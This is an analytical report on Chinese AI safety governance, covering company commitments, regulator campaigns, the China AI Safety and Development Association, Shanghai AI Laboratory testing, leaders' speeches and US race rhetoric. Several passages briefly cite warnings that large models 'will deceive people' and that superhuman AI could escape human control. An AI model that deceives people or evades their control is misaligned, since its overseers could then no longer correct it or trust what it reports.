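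The weakness is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's promise, in the second Chinese commitment, to have experts "rigorously test" its models before release. The signatories had set no pass mark, so a company could get poor test results and still release the model without breaking the commitment. DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so users can remove the safeguards. The first commitment is to take "appropriate" measures for open-source releases, but each company decides what is appropriate.

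### What regulators asked for in 2026

The promises on frontier risk remained voluntary, but a 2026 CAC campaign showed how quickly companies respond when the regulator insists. The campaign targeted unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. In its first phase, according to a July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over six million pieces of illegal information and took down nine open-source datasets.

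The digest also lists what companies did in response. Huawei began checking whether generative AI services in its app store had registered and labelled their output. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of files against known banned material. Zhipu built a model to review text, images and other media, and DeepSeek added algorithms that look for anomalies while it collects and prepares training data.

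These steps overlap with the commitments on data and testing, and they are easier to verify than the 2025 disclosures because a regulator demanded them. They also support the view that domestic control drives most of what Chinese AI companies have to do. MiniMax, the exception on the list, detected and blocked people using its AI to write viruses and phishing software. Cyberattacks are one of the dangers for which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set thresholds.

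## The China AI Safety and Development Association

Up to 2026, Chinese regulators mostly made companies filter and label content and protect their data. Scientists spoke more openly about catastrophic risk than anyone else in China. In February 2025 a group of them gained a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Several groups had competed to become that body for much of 2024.

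### From open letters to an institute

In March 2023, Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI. Two months later, he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Chinese and Western scientists signed a letter in Oxford warning that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity".

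The Oxford meeting became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The founders of the series were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an article from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, lists five meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026.

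These scientists could not commit their governments to anything, but they agreed on recommendations. In London they forecast that people with very few resources, such as small terrorist groups, would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds for such capabilities. A model that reached one would need testing before release, which might be delayed. The scientists wanted these rules in a legal compact "rather than voluntary commitments alone", which went much further than the 17 Chinese companies' promises in 2024. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, though they admitted that this would only slow its spread.

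The London statement mentions loss of control only at the end, as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. The scientists say this is because misuse is nearer. They may also have preferred a danger that Washington and Beijing could agree on, since neither government wants terrorists to have these tools.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute became public in June 2024, when Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised it at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm, and the Third Plenum's call for AI oversight the next month encouraged them further. Singer and colleagues write that over the following months several groups seemed to be competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

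Zeng was among the most active. He led the Beijing city government's safety institute and announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as a rough equivalent of the foreign institutes. DigiChina found a website that was already using the association's Chinese name that September, months before the association appeared, but it listed no people or organisations. The association looks like a settlement between rivals, since the Beijing institute did not become a member but Zeng's employer, the Academy's Institute of Automation, did, and the association's website listed Zeng among its experts.

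In October 2024, while the contest was still going on, Elmgren and Guest (2024) looked for government-linked Chinese bodies that already did the work of a safety institute and, in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, recommended five to foreign institutes. Four later joined the association or belonged to a member: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy, CAICT, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan heads. The fifth, TC260, was the body best placed to turn the association's ideas into rules for companies, but it did not join.

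China also had a diplomatic reason to create the association. It was absent when ten governments formed an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. DigiChina reports three explanations that observers gave privately for its absence: that Chinese bureaucracy had been slow, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, and that Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. Whichever was right, not having an institute had helped to keep China out, and the new association removed that obstacle.

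### Eight members and no staff

The other four members are Peking University, the Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last stands out because it belongs to the industry ministry, provides services to industry associations and military manufacturers, and had played little part in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it was there to provide administrative support, or to represent industrial development among members mainly interested in safety.

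The association was centred on Tsinghua. It used the university's address and telephone number, and three of the four people most closely connected with it worked there. It had not announced a director. DigiChina found that the association's first website named ten experts without giving their roles, and that many of the links did not work. The site was only in English, so the association was evidently addressing foreigners, since a body that meant to direct Chinese companies would have needed a site in Chinese.

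The British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and studies "safety cases", which are developers' structured arguments that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025, and AI Frontiers reported the same that autumn.

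The comparison is a little unfair, because the members had laboratories and money of their own. A network also let the Chinese government avoid choosing one of the bidders. But without staff, the network could not test models itself and depended on what each member was already willing to do. It would also have found it hard to publish a result that embarrassed a member.

### What the founders said, and to whom

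Yao, Xue, Zeng and the former diplomat Fu Ying gave the association its standing. All four had spoken about severe risks from AI, but in different ways and mostly to foreign or mixed audiences.

| Date | Speaker | What they said | Audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zeng | There is a risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind", in both the short and the long term | UN Security Council | MIRI |
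| March 2024 | Zeng | A superintelligence would see people "as humans see ants" | Interview with Concordia AI | MIRI |
| May 2024 | Yao and Xue | AI could bring "an irreversible loss of human control" (in an article with many co-authors) | Readers of the journal *Science* | Singer and colleagues |
| July 2024 | Yao | People have found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Singer and colleagues |
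| February 2025 | Fu | The leading AI powers should work together on catastrophic risk in spite of their rivalry | Readers of the South China Morning Post | Singer and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Yao | Large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough | Reported in the South China Morning Post | MIRI |
| April 2026 | Zeng | Nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence from bringing catastrophic risk | Public discussion with US Senator Bernie Sanders | MIRI |
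| April 2026 | Xue | Existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be | The same discussion | MIRI |

Yao's Shanghai speech is the best evidence that these warnings were not meant only for foreign audiences. According to AI Frontiers, the World AI Conference was then an almost exclusively domestic event, so most of his listeners came from Chinese industry, universities and government. Yao could safely be blunt because Xi had recently praised his scientific work in a public letter to him.

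Xue has usually warned of catastrophe in texts with many signatories, including two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues. In his own name he talks more about institutions. He led the drafting of a 2024 paper from several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. His language is milder than Zeng's, but as an adviser to the State Council he could influence policy more directly.

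Fu focuses on cooperation between states. She did more than anyone to explain the association abroad, although its website does not mention her. Her centre at Tsinghua has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to the centre's collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). In her article on the launch, she defended open-source models against Bengio's warning that releasing powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people to find problems. China had an interest in this argument because its companies publish many of the leading open models.

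The mildest of these appearances was at the association's launch in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Yao praised DeepSeek's low-cost models, said that AI "brings many risks and challenges" and asked for more international cooperation. Other Chinese speakers discussed legislation, standards and the use of AI in farming and medicine. The two speakers who focused on losing control of advanced AI were foreign guests, Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank. The hosts wrote this account and may have left out sharper remarks, but if it is accurate, Yao was more guarded when he represented China than when he spoke for himself at home.

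### The launch statement in two languages

In Paris, the association handed out a statement with six proposals for international cooperation. Singer and colleagues print the English and Chinese texts, which mostly agree. The table shows where they differ, with the Chinese translated literally.

| Subject | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The association's name | China AI Safety and Development Association | China AI Development and Safety Research Network |
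| Where countries want to cooperate | "AI safety and governance" | AI development and safety governance |
| False information | Combat "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" | Combat the making and spreading of false information |
| AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | "Set early warning thresholds" | Give early warning (进行预警) |
| Task of the proposed expert panels | "Risk identification and assessment" | Risk identification, testing and evaluation |

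The difference over thresholds matters most for catastrophic risk, because a promise to give early warning does not specify who decides whether and when a warning is due. The Chinese companies' commitments, which CAICT, a member of the association, had drafted two months earlier, also lacked the thresholds found in the Seoul text. A foreign reader of the English statement would therefore have thought that Chinese institutions had accepted an idea they had so far avoided putting into Chinese.

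The translator may have just chosen a smoother phrase, since an early warning usually implies some level that sets it off. The Chinese text is also no softer about the danger. It refers to catastrophic and existential risks to humanity, and calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for the means to stop the distribution of dangerous models. The English text promises less than some readers have thought. AI Frontiers writes that the statement "establishes" early warning thresholds, but the association only proposed that scientists and governments set them.

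The word order in the name fits the same pattern. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home, where official policy requires equal attention to both. But Tsinghua's English account of the launch uses both orders, with development first in the headline and safety first near the end, which weakens the evidence that the choice was deliberate. Fu's article called the body a "Network", as its Chinese name does. The English name may use "Association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined.

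### How far the government backed it

Other evidence supports Fu's statement that the association had government support. The Tsinghua account of the launch repeats it, and according to AI Frontiers, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, later confirmed it in public. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the commission might be the sponsor. Two of the eight members belong to the industry ministry, and the head of one of the ministry's laboratories spoke in Paris. The association also claimed to represent China abroad, at an official event of a summit that a Chinese vice-premier attended as Xi's special envoy. Chinese professors would hardly have done that without permission.

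The government's permission was a weak signal of commitment, because it did not pass a law, publish a budget or name a responsible department. Geopolitechs, whose author attended several of the Paris side events, called the association "a loose network without a secretariat". It suggested that the government might not have decided how to handle AI safety, or might have preferred to leave things as they were.

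Xue himself explained the association in diplomatic terms, telling the Paris audience that it brought Chinese expertise together to carry out the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the foreign-policy text to which TC260 also tied its Framework. All this supports Singer and colleagues' judgement that the government mainly wanted a place in international discussions. But it does not show that officials were indifferent to catastrophe, since they let scientists who had warned of human extinction speak for the country when they could have chosen people with less alarming views.

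### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, did the most substantive work on catastrophic risk. The state backs the laboratory mainly to support Chinese industry and make technical breakthroughs, and the laboratory trains its own large models. It was testing safety before the association existed. Its evaluation platform, OpenCompass, included tests of models' truthfulness and resistance to attack. SALAD-Bench, which the laboratory published in 2024, covered toxic content, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

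These were benchmarks, which produce scores but don't set the level at which a score becomes unacceptable. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that set such limits, with red lines and early warning indicators. A member of the association had produced, within five months, something very like the thresholds in the English launch statement.

The laboratory found that no model it tested had crossed a red line. That is reassuring only if the red lines are in the right place, and the laboratory helped set them while developing models that compete with some of those it tested. AI Frontiers judged the work a significant step for China, where researchers had previously done little on deception by AI systems or the spread of weapons knowledge, but found it far less mature than British and American work.

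Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, also sees an advantage in the laboratory's double role. He argues in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that testers need access to a model's internal workings and must understand how its training affects its behaviour, and that institutions learn this best by building models. At the conference, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, described a system that continuously tests a model's abilities, safety and tool use from development onwards.

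The laboratory lacked authority. Triolo found little public evidence that it could demand access to a company's model before release, or that a bad result would affect the regulator's approval. The American institute also depended on developers' consent, which OpenAI and Anthropic gave in agreements signed in August 2024. But those agreements were public, and the institute was a government body with no model of its own to promote.

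Concordia AI has continued the testing on its separate monitoring platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and it also reported threshold crossings. These results do not necessarily reverse the laboratory's finding a year earlier, because the platform and the framework measure risk differently, and a model may cross a threshold on the platform without crossing a red line in the framework.

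### The association in 2026

CnAISDA gained a small domestic role in July 2025, when it revised the company commitments. A year later, on 18 July 2026, it held a closed meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure during the Shanghai conference. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao divided the dangers of frontier AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", presumably a decline in people's ability to think for themselves. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety, a kind of framework that usually grades how systematically an organisation manages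 something.

The institute described the association much as it had in 2025, with the same eight members and a mission to represent China in dialogue with foreign institutes. It added research on evaluations and the development of standards to the association's tasks. Members still did the domestic work under their own names. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT was inviting companies to register for its first safety assessments of the year.

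People who attended the same conference disagreed about how far safety thinking had spread. Triolo saw a "major evolution" since 2025 and counted the association as part of a growing division of labour, in which institutions in Shanghai build the tests and those in Beijing work out which risks to test for. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote another part of the same report, heard that the leading companies treat safety as a matter of compliance and that regulators mostly use the word to mean control of information. He found that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions but was largely absent from the companies' priorities. Both accounts could be true if the safety institutes had advanced without yet changing what developers did.

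At the conference's main event, on 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a separate intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the founders and describes the organisation as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the United Nations system. The UN secretary-general nevertheless attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

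The new organisation did not take over the association's role. Its founding agreement lists safety among its aims, but Graylin describes the organisation as a programme of infrastructure and training for developing countries, and no major Western democracy joined. The association's intended partners are the safety institutes of countries such as Britain, Singapore and South Korea, which sent delegates to its evening meeting two days after the signing. Some of those partners were hard to engage, partly because of American trade restrictions on the Beijing Academy.

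The organisation showed what the Chinese government could do for an institution it wanted. Within a year of Li's proposal it had a treaty, a headquarters and 29 member states, and Xi introduced it in his first speech at the Shanghai conference. He also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. By then the association had existed for 17 months, and the government had made no comparable public commitment to it.

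## How much weight China's leaders gave to catastrophic risk

By 2025 Chinese scientists and the drafters of TC260's Framework had described catastrophic AI risk in some detail, but neither group decides what ministries spend or what companies must do. The party leadership and the State Council make those decisions. Their members' speeches abroad commit Chinese officials to little, but officials at every level must carry out party decisions and national plans.

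### What the leaders named and what they ordered

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In general terms, it calls on developers to keep AI under human control and on governments to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing it. But Xi addressed it to other countries, and it gave no Chinese ministry a task. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, which Xinhua published in full, he presented it as the first of several Chinese contributions to the world. The others included the new World AI Cooperation Organization and a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity.

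The Third Plenum's decision of July 2024, an instruction to Chinese officials, called for AI oversight systems without naming a danger. The party also published a study guide to explain the decision to members. According to Concordia AI, the guide told them not to sacrifice safety for development and urged more prevention. The usual official formula gives the two equal weight, so the guide was unusually clear that development should give way. It was less clear about what kind of safety the party meant, and a ministry could have complied by policing fraud or political content.

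In his "gray rhino" speech at Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". He also compared safety measures to a car's brakes, which a driver needs to accelerate with confidence. The comparison makes safety a way to go faster, not a reason to slow down. Concordia AI points out that when officials had called financial risks gray rhinos, the government tended to take concrete action as well.

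Two domestic texts followed within six weeks of Ding's speech, though officials had probably begun work on both before it. On 25 February the government replaced its National Emergency Response Plan of 2005 with one under which officials are to monitor AI risks. Three days later Xi led a Politburo session on building a "safer China". The session classed AI risks under public security and called for preventing harm before it occurs.

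Governments write emergency plans for events that overwhelm ordinary administration, so the new plan is closer to the subject of catastrophe than any rule on chatbots, though the duty it created was light. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that, a year later, former industry minister Miao Wei called for an AI emergency mechanism shared by several departments, with regular drills. His proposal suggests that China did not yet have such a mechanism.

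In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the meeting. Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Outsiders know his remarks mainly from a Xinhua report, so they can't tell whether he discussed weapons or runaway systems in more detail.

Premier Li Qiang, who had called human control of AI a red line, spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025). The conference's action plan and China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization were offers to other governments and placed no new duties on Chinese developers.

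The leaders had therefore asked for systems that could help in a catastrophe without telling officials which catastrophe to prepare for. Party texts are often general because ministries are supposed to fill in the details, so the details they chose are better evidence of priorities than the texts themselves.

### What the state enforced and funded

The strictest binding rules were the July 2023 rules on generative AI services open to the public. Concordia AI says the registration process under these rules resembles licensing. A developer tests its model against a bank of questions, and both the provincial and the national cyberspace authorities must approve the result. At the end of 2024, the register listed 302 services, of which 238 were added that year, about 20 a month.

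Chinese officials thus had access to models and the authority to reject them, a power the American institute lacked because it needed developers' consent. They could have addressed catastrophic risk by adding questions about pathogens or cyberattacks to the question bank and rejecting models that gave dangerous answers. The tests instead followed TC260's list of risks, which begins with political content. Because officials could have added such questions to an existing system, the omission is stronger evidence of their priorities than the lack of a wholly new system would be.

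Officials may also have thought such tests premature. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2026 speech that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. If they believed that no Chinese model could yet help a terrorist much, they had little reason to test for it. That would explain the gap in testing in 2023 and 2024 better than in 2026, when Chinese models were close to the best American ones.

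China's leaders gave far more specific orders about spreading AI through the economy than about guarding against its risks. They announced the AI+ initiative in 2024, and the State Council issued an action plan in August 2025. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports a target of integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The head of the state planning commission expected AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan by then. Their calls for early warning and emergency response included no comparable figures.

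Analysts disagree about whether AI+ is also a bid for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, argues that the plan wrote AGI-linked targets into China's modernisation programme, and that the party sees frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI as reinforcing each other. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the plan. Concordia AI indirectly supports this by saying that the 2026 five-year plan was the first major national policy document to use the term since 2023. Jamestown therefore seems to be interpreting targets that don't use the term. If its interpretation is right, China's leaders had more cause to worry about loss of control than their regulations suggest.

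Concordia AI reports that one state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. China's government wrote the danger into long-term plans and regulated something else first, much as it would have if it agreed with the think tank. The ranking doesn't prove that China's leaders reasoned the same way, but it shows that a Chinese institution could take the danger seriously and still advise against acting on it soon.

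The government's arms control white paper warns about AI combined with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. According to Concordia AI, the white paper does not address AI-assisted biological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks.

### The national AI law

A national law would have been the obvious place to define dangerous AI and set penalties for releasing it. In May 2024 the State Council listed an AI law as "under preparation". Two months later an official of the legislature signalled that lawmakers would move more slowly, relying on existing regulations or passing minor legislation. By March 2025 the legislature's standing committee was promising only to "strengthen legislative research". A group of experts updated its own draft AI law that year (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #20*, 2025), but such drafts have no official force.

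Lawmakers added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but Concordia AI found no new legal requirements in it. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, who chairs the standing committee, again promised more research, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). The State Council went further in May. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that its agenda included plans to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. But Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) mentions no AI bill among those it highlights from the legislature's own agenda, which cover subjects such as road traffic, childcare and corruption.

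The delay in passing a comprehensive AI law is weak evidence of how much China's leaders worried about catastrophic risk. Such a law would have to settle disputes over data, liability and copyright, any of which could hold it up. Regulators can also bind companies faster through their own rules, as they did in 2026 when they banned AI partners for minors. But a government alarmed about dangerous models didn't need to wait for a comprehensive law, since an official from the legislature had raised the option of smaller laws.

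### Five-year plan and Xi's words on control

The five-year plan of March 2026 sets national priorities until 2030, and state budgets and officials' incentives follow it. It calls for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI notes that this closely follows what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025. Within eleven months, his remarks had become planning language for the whole bureaucracy, an influence that a scientist's open letter cannot have in China.

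The plan's only examples of dangers are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Concordia AI thinks general wording is sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is a good reason to leave out technical detail, but it doesn't explain why the planners chose those three dangers over weapons or loss of control.

Others at the same annual meetings were more direct. The industry minister said that AI must "remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi An-Xin and sits on a national advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. He proposed using more AI in cyber defence, which is his company's business.

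Xi's own language changed in 2026. In January he raised loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies. In Shanghai in July he said China must constantly refine its measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in the DigiChina forum that the July speech was his first known mention of the danger in connection with AI specifically. Chinese officials had long wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), but that word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and "loss of control" (失控) is harder to interpret in that last sense.

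Arcesati still doubts that Chinese leaders share AI safety researchers' worry that a system's goals may come to differ from its makers'. The day before Xi spoke, the party's leading theory journal published an essay that took human control to include preserving people's own judgement and power. Arcesati sees Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks as a possible sign of worry about flaws in the models themselves. But these terms seem to match categories in TC260's Framework, where the inherent risks include foreign export controls, so it is unclear from the phrase alone whether Xi meant deceptive models or a chip embargo.

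The order of the speech also suggests his priorities. The first of his four points was about innovation and growth, and the second was about risk. He wanted AI to be a "fine steed" that gallops with "both speed and stability". Ding had similarly wanted good brakes so that the car could go faster.

Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift, partly because safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks on AI. She connects the shift to the progress of Chinese models. Better models are more dangerous, but they also give China foreign customers to reassure, and she leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish as a result. Such tests would be much better evidence of leaders' concern than the speech, particularly if officials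 added them to the existing approval process, because they would then delay Chinese companies while impressing few people abroad.

Restrictions on open models would be harder to interpret. In July 2026 the press reported that Beijing might limit foreign access to these models, and Arcesati could not tell whether officials feared unsafe AI or losing Chinese know-how. Concordia AI later described new Chinese export controls on AI as "not the end of open weight".

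### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the advance of their models. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei also thought a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require Chinese cooperation.

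Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Although "fear-mongering" on its own sounds like a dismissal of warnings about AI, Guo may have been rejecting the idea that China is dangerous. The English account in the state newspaper Global Times, *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, has him objecting to "threat narratives" instead, and adds that the reporter had also asked about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security.

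Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify, and to say specifically how China assessed the risk of people using AI to produce biological weapons. Guo's written answer, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), was fuller and milder. He said AI's rapid development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that China took the risks seriously and worked to prevent misuse. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he also said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

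Guo did not mention biological weapons, although Bloomberg had asked about them, or say whether China would slow down. The silence on a slowdown is more surprising. President Trump had already played down calls for one, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", so China could have embarrassed Washington by offering to slow down if the United States did, with little risk of having to keep its word. Guo made no such offer, which suggests that Beijing disliked the idea of a slowdown even as a talking point. Amodei's terms may have contributed, because a slowdown combined with chip controls would have helped American companies stay ahead. Guo's answer fits a government that accepts that AI could escape control and wants better safeguards, but doesn't see the pace of development as the problem.

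### Does putting development first show a lack of concern?

Sceptics point to what China's leaders chose to measure and enforce. The leaders set a target for AI adoption, approved about 20 public AI services a month, and left weapons and loss of control out of the tests. If they had seriously feared a catastrophe, sceptics argue, they would have given up some growth to prevent one, and the record to 2025 contains no clear example of this.

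Those who think the United States missed a partner in China can reply that the United States also puts development first. Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in his first days back in office, and he treated calls for a slowdown in 2026 as a distraction from winning. If putting growth first proves that a government doesn't care about catastrophe, then neither government cared, and American officials had no grounds for singling out China.

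The American government was equally reluctant to slow down, which is a good answer to the charge that China was unusually careless. It doesn't establish that China was a willing partner, because two governments that are both reluctant to slow down have nothing to offer each other on that subject. The comparison is also imperfect, because Chinese regulators, unlike American ones, could already hold back a public chatbot until it passed their tests. This made China's failure to test for catastrophic risk more of a choice.

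This is partly because the word *anquan* is broad. In December 2024 a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, published an essay on AI and national security. According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay rejects developing first and governing later, and recommends preventing the misuse of AI for biological and other weapons. It also counts developing AI more slowly than other countries as a security risk. For an official who thinks this way, holding back a Chinese model may reduce one danger to *anquan* and increase another, so an order to put *anquan* first does not settle whether to release the model.

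Such an official would find some forms of cooperation much easier than others. Graylin and colleagues think proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI are unlikely to win support from Chinese authorities, while joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks may do better. Stopping terrorists puts little burden on Chinese industry and doesn't require anyone in Beijing to believe that superintelligence is near.

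## American race rhetoric and the Chinese institutions

In September 2024, nine days after TC260 published Framework 1.0, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, proposed much the same common ground. She spoke of risks "that we are aligned in wanting to avoid", such as AI applied to nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, and said every country ought to be able to agree that those were bad, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. The San Francisco meeting, planned for November, was to bring together government AI safety bodies from nine countries and the European Union, but not China.

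Raimondo spoke of shared dangers while her department planned the work on them without China. Rhetoric and policy can differ in this way, and a government can also denounce a rival while scientists from both countries keep talking. People who claim that race rhetoric wasted a chance to cooperate often fail to separate the two. Their claim is true only if American officials had some possible response to the Chinese institutions and talk of a race stopped them from making it.

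### What Americans said

Before January 2025 the language of racing came mostly from Congress and its advisers. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The next day Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting that he wanted to make sure the Chinese Communist Party did not get to "write the rules of the road". Time reports both statements, as well as Raimondo's warning to the same meeting against advancing AI "without thinking of the consequences". In late January 2025 Singer listed Jake Sullivan, who had by then left office as Biden's national security adviser, among those who thought the great powers had to coordinate to prevent catastrophic harm.

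American leaders changed their tone on AI within days of Trump's inauguration. On 21 January 2025 Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling him that "America must win the AI war". *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the advertisement pointed readers to a five-point plan for more federal investment in AI. On 23 January Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. OpenAI quoted that sentence at the start of its 13 March letter of proposals for the government's AI plan (Lehane, 2025). On 9 April Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, appeared before a House committee. In his written statement, he said he would discuss how the United States could "stay ahead of China" and thanked members for their bipartisan interest (Wang, 2025).

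Companies had reasons to talk this way, since a government that believes it is in a war spends money on it. But people who used this rhetoric were not always hostile to safety work. In the letter behind the advertisement, Wang also asked the White House to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for testing AI systems. An official who agreed with the whole letter could still have wanted to know how Chinese laboratories tested their systems.

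Critics of American race rhetoric most often cite Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February 2025, but most of his complaints were about European regulation, large companies that ask for safety rules to keep out competitors, and ideological bias in AI. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, which depended on power plants and chip factories. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) also focused on his criticism of European regulation. Deseret News (2025) adds that he described content moderation as "authoritarian censorship".

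Vance's speech lasted about fifteen and a half minutes, and less than two of them bear on China, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He did not name China in that part. He said that authoritarian regimes steal AI, subsidise cheap cameras and 5G equipment, and use them to get inside other countries' networks, and that a country that bought from them was "chaining" itself to "an authoritarian master". His government, he said, would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities" that threatened Americans. He told the other governments in the room that partnership with such regimes was never worthwhile.

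A government could have heeded this warning about suppliers and still compared safety tests with Chinese scientists, but Vance made no such exception. Within the same fifteen minutes, he dismissed both safety as a subject and China as a partner, so a foreign official considering contact with a Chinese safety body had two reasons to expect American displeasure.

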